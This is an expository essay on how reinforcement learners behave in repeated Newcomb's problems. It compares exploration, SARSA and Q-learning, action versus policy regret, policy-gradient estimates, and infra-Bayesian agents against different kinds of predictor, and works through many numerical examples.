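Each policy earns the same average return, V, under the action predictor as under the sampling predictor, but the action with the higher value under one has the lower value under the other. V depends on how often the box is full and how often the agent two-boxes. Whether the two happen in the same rounds affects the action values but not V. The agent's average earnings alone therefore can't show which of the two predictors it faces.

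At ε = 0.1, exploration costs a one-boxing policy an average of $99,900 per round with either predictor, but for different reasons. With the action predictor, ordinary rounds still pay the full million, and each exploratory round pays $999,000 less. With the sampling predictor, the loss comes from the box being empty in a tenth of all rounds, whichever action the agent takes in them (own calculation). Exploratory rounds then pay $1,000 more on average than ordinary ones, so a learner that looked for the cost of exploration only in its exploratory rounds would miss it.

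Preferring one-boxing still earns far more than preferring two-boxing. With both predictors the lead is

[M − ε(M − K)] − [K + ε(M − K)] = (1 − 2ε)(M − K)

One-boxing's lead over two-boxing is $979,020 at ε = 0.01, $799,200 at ε = 0.1 and $199,800 at ε = 0.4. It reaches zero only at ε = 0.5, where both preferences lead to the same coin flip. Predictor errors shrink the lead further. If an action predictor is right with probability a, the lead is (1 − 2ε)[(2a − 1)M − K], or $639,200 at a = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 (own calculation). So below ε = 0.5, exploration alone never makes two-boxing the better preference with these predictors.

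With a preference predictor, exploration raises the value of a one-boxing policy by εK, so cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers that value by $90. The same cut raises the value by $89,910 with an action or sampling predictor, and from $100 to $1,000,010 with the threshold predictor (own calculation).

### A sure sum or the boxes

Whether a learner accounts for the reward it loses by exploring depends on its update rule, but this difference can't appear in Newcomb's problem alone. Bell and colleagues note that the two best-known rules, Q-learning and SARSA, are equivalent in problems with a single state when future rewards don't count. The rules differ once the agent has a decision to make before Newcomb's problem.

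Suppose the agent first chooses between a sure $950,000, which ends the round, and entering a room where it plays Newcomb's problem against an error-free action predictor. Entering pays nothing in itself, there is no discounting, and the agent explores at ε = 0.1 at both stages. Inside the room it learns to prefer one-boxing. To value the decision to enter, the agent has to carry a figure back from the second stage to the first, and the two rules carry back different figures:

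SARSA: Q(enter) ← (1 − α)Q(enter) + α × Q(the action the agent then takes)

Q-learning: Q(enter) ← (1 − α)Q(enter) + α × (the higher of Q(one-box) and Q(two-box))

The SARSA learner updates its estimate for entering toward $1,000,000 nine times out of ten and toward $1,000 otherwise. The estimate therefore averages $900,100, which is V from the table, so the learner takes the sure $950,000. The Q-learner always updates toward $1,000,000, so it enters. It then explores inside the room as the SARSA learner does and earns $900,100 on average, $49,900 less than the sum it turned down. Over all rounds, including those with first-stage exploration, the SARSA learner averages $945,010 and the Q-learner $905,090 (own calculation).

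The textbook section *Q-learning* illustrates this difference with the standard example of a walk along a cliff. An agent crossing a grid loses 1 point per step, and stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off when it explores. The fall corresponds to a random two-boxing round in the two-stage problem. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in general, SARSA with a fixed exploration rate converges to the values of the exploring policy, not to the optimal values.

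The Q-learner's valuation is correct for an agent that will stop exploring once it is in the room, and the SARSA learner's is correct for one that will keep exploring. If someone trained both agents, froze their preferences and switched exploration off, the Q-learner would collect $1,000,000 per round and the SARSA learner $950,000. If ε instead falls slowly, the SARSA learner also learns to enter once ε is below about 0.05005 (own calculation). The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* recommends learning the value of the policy the agent carries out when large negative rewards make it dangerous to ignore exploration.

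That cutoff is close enough to 0.05 for the definition of ε to matter. If ε counts uniformly random picks, as some authors define it, an agent with ε = 0.1 two-boxes in only a twentieth of its rounds. Entering is then worth $950,050, which is $50 more than staying out, so a SARSA learner with accurate estimates enters. Accurate estimates are also hard to get. At a constant α of 0.1 and the original exploration rate, the figure that SARSA carries back varies so much that Q(enter) has a standard deviation of about $69,000. This exceeds the $49,900 difference between the two options, so the agent's preference would keep changing. *Expected SARSA* avoids this noise by carrying back the average over the actions the agent might take (own calculation).

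With a sampling predictor in the room, an agent that one-boxed with probability 0.9 would again earn $900,100 on average by entering. SARSA would learn that value for entering, but Q-learning would learn $901,000, the value of two-boxing to an agent that usually one-boxes (own calculation). Q-learning relies on the *Bellman optimality equation*, by which the value of a situation under the best policy equals the highest action value there. Bell and colleagues point out that the best policy in their version of Newcomb's problem doesn't satisfy this equation. With the classic prizes, always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, while the highest action value under that policy is $1,001,000. No policy earns $1,001,000 on average, so a Q-learner that used it as the value of entering would turn down a sure $1,000,500 to play for $1,000,000 (own calculation).

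### Action regret and policy regret

Researchers who study learning in repeated tasks usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what some alternative would have earned. In Newcomb's problem, that judgment depends on the alternative chosen for comparison.

The usual measure, *external regret* (here called "action regret"), compares the agent with the best single action, holding fixed how the environment responded to what the agent actually did. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari object to using this measure when the environment reacts to the agent, because it describes a "peculiar situation" in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's earnings with what the alternative would have earned if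 the agent had actually followed it and the environment had reacted accordingly. Their definition uses sequences of actions. In a more recent definition, from *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies, which suits a predictor that reads the policy.

With an error-free action predictor the two measures agree. The payout depends only on the current action, so it makes no difference whether the agent two-boxes once or always, and an agent that one-boxes with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)(M − K) per round on either measure. With a sampling predictor they come apart. Two-boxing looks better by K in every round in which the agent one-boxed, so action regret is pK. Policy regret is still (1 − p)(M − K), because always one-boxing would earn M (own calculation):

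| p | V | Action regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $900,100 | $900 | $99,900 |
| 0.1 | $100,900 | $100 | $899,100 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

The agent in the second row explores, unlike the agent in the first. It earns $99,900 less, but its action regret is $100 lower. The agent with no action regret earns the least.

Action regret is also pK with the preference and threshold predictors, since two-boxing then pays K more whatever is in the box (own calculation). It measures how often the agent gave up $1,000, regardless of how often the box was full.

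Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe this failure in general terms. An agent can lower its regret by earning more, or it can "cheat" by making the alternatives look bad. In their example, an agent finds an action that always leads the opponent to assign the maximum loss to every option, and then repeats that action. Its regret stops growing because no other action would have helped in the next round. Always two-boxing works in much the same way, because it keeps the opaque box empty, so one-boxing would pay nothing.

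No agent can keep both action regret and policy regret low against a sampling predictor, because low action regret requires one-boxing in a vanishing share of rounds and low policy regret requires two-boxing in a vanishing share (own calculation). *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts exist for opponents that respond to a player's recent actions. Its example is a game in which repeating the last two actions earns 1/2, departing from two identical actions earns 1, and any action earns 0 if the last two differed. A player who never changes action earns 1/2 per round but has an action regret of 1/2 per round, because one departure would have earned 1. As described, the game doesn't quite force the conflict. A player who switches every second round also averages 1/2 and has no action regret (own calculation), so Newcomb's problem with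 a sampling predictor is the cleaner example.

The 2018 paper also shows that if both players in a game use suitably stable learning algorithms with low external regret, their policy regret is low too. This doesn't guarantee low policy regret for a Newcomb agent facing a sampling predictor, because the predictor has no payoffs of its own to learn from and responds to a change of policy in the same round.

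Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent that reacts to its actions, because an opponent might punish the learner's first action forever. A learner can guarantee low policy regret if the opponent's memory is limited.

### An agent that tests promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, find it implausible to demand low action regret of a rational agent, and use a version of Newcomb's problem to show why. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more than that. The average reward is

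1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4

which rises with p throughout. The action regret is p²/4, which also rises with p. At selected values of p (own calculation):

| p | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average reward | Action regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.7225 | 0.2025 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimised regret would always two-box and earn a third of what it could. Using the ratio of the best action's value to the agent's earnings, instead of the difference, favours the same policy. In a variant where both actions always pay 1/4 + p/2, with p the probability of one-boxing, every policy has zero regret, although always one-boxing earns three times as much as always two-boxing. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that decision theorists disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem,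 and a defender of two-boxing would reply that regret measures the right thing, since the agent can't change what is in the box. That reply is harder to make about the variant, where regret gives no reason to prefer either action.

Their own standard avoids rewards for actions the agent didn't take. In each round a *boundedly rational inductive agent* chooses an action and estimates its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

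- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

One way to build such an agent is with an auction in which hypotheses bid their promised rewards for control of the next action. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of funds.

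If one option is sure to pay at least some amount whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can work this out efficiently, its average reward will reach at least that amount. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from this that their agents learn to one-box. Whether one-boxing meets the condition again depends on the predictor. One-boxing reliably pays $1,000,000 if the predictor foresees each choice, including tests. When the agent then tests a hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and estimates the reward at $1,001,000, it receives $1,000 and trusts the hypothesis less. If the agent tested by a random draw that the predictor couldn't foresee, a preference predictor would leave the million in place, and the same estimate would be correct as long as the tests were rare (own calculation). So these agents one-box partly because their tests are predictable, and not only because they refuse to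 count regret.

### Which regret a two-boxer should feel

Abram Demski, one of the paper's three authors, argued about regret with Vanessa Kosoy in 2019, in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learner will one-box in the repeated problem "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", which is right for an action predictor. She later noted that a predictor that responds to the *probability* of an action is harder to handle, because the agent can hardly discover from experience that the predictor does this.

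Demski raised a case in which the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, but the rounds are far apart and the agent discounts the future steeply. The agent therefore prefers $1,000 now to a full box next time. Demski argued that it can still imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having it, and that a proper definition of this regret would let a learner one-box. Kosoy replied that two-boxing is correct and leaves nothing to regret, because the agent by assumption cares mostly about the first round and would get less utility from one-boxing.

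If the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs K now and brings M at the next meeting. One-boxing therefore pays unless the agent discounts so steeply that it values a dollar at the next meeting at less than K/M dollars now, a tenth of a cent (own calculation). An agent that impatient has no policy regret when it two-boxes, provided that it measures its earnings with the same discounting. Demski accepted Kosoy's conclusion for a predictor whose first guess is fixed.

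He didn't accept it for a predictor that can study the agent's source code before the first round. A one-boxing agent would then find the million in the first round, and a two-boxer would have a policy regret of M − K in that round, however little it cared about later ones (own calculation). Kosoy objected that the agent would have to learn that the predictor gets the first round right, for instance by meeting many predictors. Demski suggested that the agent could practise on smaller problems of the same kind before it had to choose, and so learn that deciding early and predictably gives better results.

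## Learners that explore and evaluate whole policies

An ε-greedy agent tries single actions and credits each reward to the action it took. A learner can instead try whole policies. It picks a value of p, the probability of one-boxing, plays by it for a while, and credits the average reward to p. That average covers every round played with p, so it estimates the policy value V. If the predictor can see which policy the agent is trying, the agent learns to one-box.

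### Holding each policy for a block of rounds

Suppose an agent considers six policies, from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of 0.2, and holds each one for a block of 100 rounds. In every round it draws its action from the current policy. At the end of the block it records its average reward, and after six blocks it prefers the policy with the highest average. The expected averages depend on the predictor. Here the preference predictor forecasts whichever action the current policy makes more likely (own calculation):

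| Policy p | Action or sampling predictor | Preference predictor | Threshold predictor (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $200,800 | $800 | $800 |
| 0.4 | $400,600 | $600 | $600 |
| 0.6 | $600,400 | $1,000,400 | $400 |
| 0.8 | $800,200 | $1,000,200 | $200 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

With a sampling predictor, the agent ends up always one-boxing. The block with p = 1 pays exactly $1,000,000 every round. The block with p = 0.8 could beat it only if the box were full in all 100 rounds, which has a chance of about two in ten billion. So 600 rounds are almost always enough (own calculation). An agent that compares action values, by contrast, needs nearly a million rounds to detect the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing.

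That advantage still exists. Within the block with p = 0.8, the agent's two-boxing rounds pay $1,000 more on average than its one-boxing rounds. But the agent only compares blocks, so this doesn't affect what it learns.

Against the preference predictor, the agent learns to one-box with probability p = 0.6. This keeps the box full and lets the agent take the extra $1,000 in 40% of rounds. With more candidate values of p, it would choose one closer to one half. Against the threshold predictor, it picks p = 1, the only candidate above the threshold. It would miss the extra $50 from p = 0.95 unless it tried that policy too.

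Exploring whole policies also costs money. If the agent spends one block in ten on a randomly chosen policy other than p = 1, it averages $940,060 per round against the sampling predictor (own calculation). But those blocks don't make two-boxing look better, so the agent can reduce its exploration over time without first learning to two-box.

### What the predictor has to see

The example assumes that the predictor knows which policy the agent is using in the current block. If it knows only the schedule, with p = 1 in nine blocks out of ten and another policy in one block out of ten, it can't adjust its prediction to the current block. The agent one-boxes 94% of the time overall, so the predictor fills the box with probability 0.94 in every block. Blocks with p = 1 then average $940,000 and blocks with p = 0 average $941,000 (own calculation), so two-boxing is again better by K. The predictor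 is now predicting from the agent's rule for choosing policies, and it can no more foresee a trial block than an ε-greedy agent's random action.

A predictor that learns from the agent's behaviour also takes time to adjust when the agent changes policy. Suppose it bases each forecast on one of the agent's last 20 actions, picked at random, and the agent alternates between always one-boxing and always two-boxing. If the agent keeps each policy for 100 rounds, on average 10.5% of the forecasts in each block still reflect the previous policy. One-boxing blocks then average $895,000 per round and two-boxing blocks $106,000, so the agent still learns to one-box. If it switches policy every round, half of the last 20 actions are one-boxing whichever policy it is using, so one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000 (own calculation). The agent has to keep each policy long enough for the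 rewards to reflect forecasts based on that policy.

Waiting for the environment to adjust to a policy isn't enough if the learner then evaluates the wrong thing. Chen and Huang describe earlier work on environments that adjust only gradually to a deployed policy. The method in that work aims for a performatively stable policy, which in Newcomb's problem is two-boxing.

### Visible types and past success

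Evolution can act as the learner if each individual keeps one policy for life. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match members of two populations, predictors and choosers. Predictors predict a chooser's choice by observing the chooser's type. Choosers who follow the "Backtracking Principle" take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility, and they one-box. Those who follow the "Disconnection Principle" ignore it and two-box. Albert and Heiner conclude that evolution favours backtrackers, given predictability, and that this result doesn't depend on unusual causal assumptions.

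With the classic prizes and perfectly visible types, a backtracker earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000. If offspring are proportional to earnings, the ratio of backtrackers to two-boxers grows a thousandfold each generation. Starting from one in a million, backtrackers make up half the population after two generations. If predictors could see only the overall mix of types, both types would find the box full equally often, and two-boxers would earn K more, so evolution would favour them (own calculation). The result therefore depends on types being visible, just as the result in the block example depends on the predictor seeing the agent's current policy.

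*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) assumes a simpler kind of learner than the paper by Bell and colleagues, which Caspar Oesterheld also worked on. The agent faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and follows the *law of effect*, which means it does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. It doesn't need a theory of what would have happened if it had acted differently, which no one can test. Oesterheld shows that such an agent ends up following evidential decision theory. He calls the proof trivial but thinks the result is useful because many people find it surprising and because it shows how simple AI systems behave in these problems.

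Bell and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem that value learners can settle only on ratifiable policies by pointing to what each learner assigns values to. In the work of Oesterheld and of Albert and Heiner, the learner assigns values to policies, or more generally to whatever it chooses, and converges to the best of those it considers. In Bell and colleagues' paper, the agent chooses policies but assigns values to actions.

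The law of effect, on which agents repeat what has worked well in the past, doesn't settle whether a learner should compare actions or policies. Against a sampling predictor, an agent that has always played p = 0.8 and compares its actions will find that two-boxing has worked better by $1,000, while an agent that has tried several policies and compares those will find that one-boxing has worked better by hundreds of thousands of dollars (own calculation).

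*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also distinguishes an evidential agent that treats only its next action as evidence from one that treats its whole future policy as evidence. "Policy" there means a deterministic plan for the agent's later actions, so the two agents agree when there is only one decision to make. Both also plan with a model of the environment that they are given. A sampling predictor responds to a probability, so looking further ahead in this sense wouldn't help a learner facing one.

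### Predictable exploration

Random exploration shows an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably, so in *Predictable Exploration*, Demski suggests exploring in a way that others can easily predict. He says he hadn't got very far with the idea, and he sees two problems with it.

One problem is that the agent may foresee its own exploration. Demski has in mind agents that use a logical inductor to predict their own actions. If such an agent can tell that it will one-box this round, its expected reward given two-boxing may be undefined, or a poor estimate based on a case it has almost ruled out.

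This isn't a problem for an ε-greedy learner, because it never estimates how likely its next action is. If the predictor can foresee the learner's exploration, the learner faces an action predictor.

The other problem is that other players can exploit a predictable agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who can foresee that an agent will cooperate can defect. The agent would find that predictable cooperation earns a low payoff, and would probably learn to defect.

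Demski's reply to this second problem is to explore policies that respond to the other player. His example is *NicerBot*, which estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose NicerBot's estimate is accurate, it adds 0.05, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection, 15 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A player who always defects against NicerBot earns 5.5 on average. The player earns more by cooperating more often, up to 10.25 when it cooperates 95% of the time, and earns 10 if it always cooperates (own calculation). So a player who sees that the agent is trying out NicerBot has good reason to cooperate nearly all the time. The agent then learns that being NicerBot earns it more and starts doing it in ordinary rounds too.

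Demski acknowledges gaps in this account. Evidential and causal agents built on logical inductors would still defect against NicerBot. A very shrewd player might also defect, giving up reward now to teach the agent that only a more generous policy earns cooperation. One commenter on the post objects that NicerBot isn't really exploitable, since it hardly cooperates with a defector.

Demski proposes splitting the decision into two stages so that the agent can't foresee its own exploration. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses that early state to choose a policy, with some random exploration. It then runs the inductor for longer, and the policy turns the later beliefs into an action. The agent can't predict the exploration from the early state, so its estimates for each policy still make sense. Other players who compute for longer can predict it, so they respond to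 the policy the agent is trying. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could work out the early choice, including any exploration, before filling the box. Every round would then be like a block in the example above.

In the two-stage method, a learner that chooses a policy early knows less and may choose badly, but one that chooses late may be too late for its choice to influence anyone. Demski wants the learner to choose at the earliest sensible stage, but says it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean. At an early stage, the learner also can't consider every possible way to respond to its later beliefs, so he suggests policies that depend on only a few important beliefs.

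Timing matters most when the agent can out-think the predictor. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast before it acts. If it then treats the forecast as fixed, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. Demski believes that predictable exploration of policies solves this problem. An early state of a logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor that reasons better than it does, and can commit to one-boxing. The discussion gives less reason for hope about agents that search for proofs. Such an agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor is reliable, and probably no stopping point meets both conditions.

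Demski's proposal doesn't include an implementation or a convergence proof. The six-policy agent doesn't need most of the proposal for the simple repeated Newcomb's problem, because the agent has no beliefs about its own next action and no opponent is trying to exploit it.

### Policy gradients

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy itself, in the direction estimated to raise the average reward, instead of choosing actions by comparing their values. But the standard way to estimate that direction still gives credit to single actions rather than to the whole policy, and against a sampling predictor the estimate points in the wrong direction.

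The standard estimate is called the *score-function* estimate. After each round, the agent multiplies its reward r by the rate at which the log-probability of its action changes with p. If it one-boxed, the estimate of the slope is r/p. If it two-boxed, the estimate is −r/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, a sampling predictor gives four equally likely outcomes (own calculation):

| Action | Box | Reward | Estimated slope |
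|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | $1,000,000 | +$2,000,000 |
| One-boxing | Empty | $0 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | Full | $1,001,000 | −$2,002,000 |
| Two-boxing | Empty | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

The average of the last column is −$1,000. In general, the expected estimate is

p × Q(one-box)/p − (1 − p) × Q(two-box)/(1 − p) = pM − (pM + K) = −K

The policy value is V = K + p(M − K), so its true slope is M − K, or $999,000. The estimate leaves out M because it holds the chance of a full box fixed while p changes. An agent that follows the estimate in small enough steps moves towards two-boxing. With the smaller prizes of 10 and 5, the true slope is +5 and the estimate averages −5 (own calculation).

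The method is correct for some predictors. With an error-free action predictor, Q(one-box) − Q(two-box) is M − K, so the estimate is correct. With the preference predictor in the block example, the estimate is also correct wherever the slope exists, but the slope doesn't include the jump at one half. The policy value falls by K for each unit of p on both sides of one half and rises by $1,000,000 as p passes it. An agent that starts at p = 0.8 and follows the true slope lowers p past one half, loses the $1,000,000 and ends up two-boxing (own calculation).

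At the classic stakes, chance might determine the outcome long before the bias does, because an agent that takes large steps could drift towards either action. The estimates at p = 0.5 have a standard deviation of about $1.4 million, so the agent would need about two million rounds at that policy to bring the standard error down to $1,000. Subtracting the average reward from r, a common way to reduce noise, halves the number of rounds but leaves the expected slope at −K (own calculation).

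Bell and colleagues list policy-gradient methods among the algorithms their analysis could be extended to. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) ran the closest experiment. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, they tested standard agents in environments that simulate a copy of the agent and respond to what the copy does. They note that one-boxing is clearly the best strategy in this version of Newcomb's problem.

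In one of Alexander and colleagues' environments, a button appears in a quarter of all turns. The agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. When there is no button, the environment checks whether the agent would push one if it were there, and gives −1 if it would and +1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing therefore averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5, although pushing is better whenever the button is there. Alexander and colleagues ran each agent for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. Two policy-gradient agents, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.498 and −0.242. Two agents that learn action values averaged −0.449 and −0.467.

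All four did worse than an agent that pushes the button half the time, which would average zero. If x is the probability of pushing, the average reward is 0.5 − x, which has a slope of −1. The score-function estimate of this slope uses only the turns with a button and comes out at +0.5 (own calculation). PPO's better result corresponds to pushing about 74% of the time. That figure covers the whole run, so PPO may only have been slower to learn the wrong policy.

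Several changes could correct the agent's estimate of the slope in Newcomb's problem. One is to compare blocks again, playing 100 rounds at p = 0.4 and 100 at p = 0.6. The expected averages are $400,600 and $600,400, and dividing their difference by 0.2 gives the true slope of $999,000. The standard error is about $346,000 (own calculation), so the estimate would almost always have the right sign.

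The agent can also calculate the missing term. *QPLEX Decision Processes* (2026) gives a policy-gradient theorem for problems in which rewards and transitions depend on how likely the agent is to be in each state. Changing the policy at one step then changes these probabilities and the rewards at all later steps. An ordinary Markov decision process has no such indirect effect on the reward in a given state. Newcomb's problem with a sampling predictor fits this form if the agent's latest action counts as its state. Raising p has a direct effect of −K and an indirect effect of M, for a total of M − K (own calculation). To use this method, the agent has to know or estimate how the box's contents depend on p.

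Bell and colleagues also mention learning a function that predicts the expected reward of any policy. In principle this avoids the problems of learners that value actions, but they say it remains to be seen how practical it is. With only two actions, it could be as simple as fitting a line to a record of p and the reward in each round. The agent would have to record p, which an ordinary ε-greedy learner doesn't do.

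### An infra-Bayesian agent that was told the rules

Aryal and colleagues' agent also compares whole policies, but it calculates their values from a description of the problem. It uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for agents whose hypotheses can't capture everything about their environment. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every possibility, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities (*Knightian uncertainty*) and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected reward.

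In one version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are $10 and $1, and the predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. The agent's policy is p, its probability of taking only the opaque box. At α = 1 the predictor fills that box with probability p, and at α = 0.5 it flips a coin to decide. In each round, the agent calculates the expected reward for each of a set of candidate values of p, picks the best one and draws its action from that policy. The environment receives both the policy and the action.

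Always one-boxing earns 10α on average, and always two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1. These averages are 9 and 2 at α = 0.9, and 5 and 6 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.55 every policy earns 5.5 (own calculation). Aryal and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 episodes and found that the agent consistently chose the best policy, one-boxing when α was above 0.55 and two-boxing when it was below.

This result concerns planning rather than learning, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The 1,000 episodes were run to average out luck, not to train the agent. An agent that knows the environment exactly has only one hypothesis, so its worst-case expected reward is the same as its expected reward. A Bayesian agent given the same description of the environment would therefore choose the same policy if it also compared whole policies (own calculation).

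The worst-case rule gives a different answer if the agent knows only that α lies between 0.5 and 1. Always one-boxing guarantees 5 on average, and always two-boxing guarantees 1. One-boxing with probability 0.5 guarantees 5.5, the most that any policy can guarantee. But at p = 0.5 the box is full half the time whatever α is. If the predictor's draw is independent of the agent's, all four payouts are equally likely for any α, so the agent can't learn from its rewards how accurate the predictor is (own calculation). It would have to try other policies to learn that one-boxing could earn up to 10.

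### What noise is for

Infra-Bayesian theory also covers agents that meet a perfect predictor repeatedly. The worst case ranges over the policies that the predictor might have forecast. If the agent's action contradicts a forecast, that possibility is logically impossible and no longer counts against the agent. When the box is opaque, one-boxing contradicts a forecast of two-boxing. That leaves only a full box, so one-boxing guarantees the million. An agent that includes this model among its hypotheses must learn to one-box to keep its regret low.

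This reasoning can fail when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in a box only if it expects the agent to take just that box *on seeing it full*. An agent with this policy could still face an empty box in every round. The predictor might have forecast that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, and since the agent never sees a full box, it never contradicts that forecast. In the worst case, this good policy earns no more than a bad one, so an agent can have low regret without ever learning to one-box.

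The *ε-noisy* version of the problem adds a small probability, written η here because ε denotes exploration, that the predictor fills the box even though it expects two-boxing. The agent then sees a full box from time to time whatever the forecast was. If it takes only that box, it contradicts the forecast of two-boxing. The possibility that the predictor has expected two-boxing all along loses a share η of its weight each round, leaving (1 − η)ⁿ after n rounds. Over enough rounds, the agent's worst-case average therefore approaches the full million, and one-boxing on seeing a full box becomes the best policy.

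So the noise partly serves the purpose that exploration serves for other learners, although the agent never acts at random. The predictor's errors put the agent in a situation that it would otherwise never face, where it can show what its policy is. The noise has to stay below 1 − K/M, or 99.9%, because above that level an agent that takes both boxes would find the million often enough to do better. Very rare errors also work, but slowly. At η = 0.01, the weight of the pessimistic possibility falls below 1% after 459 rounds, and at one error in a million this takes about 4.6 million rounds (own calculation).
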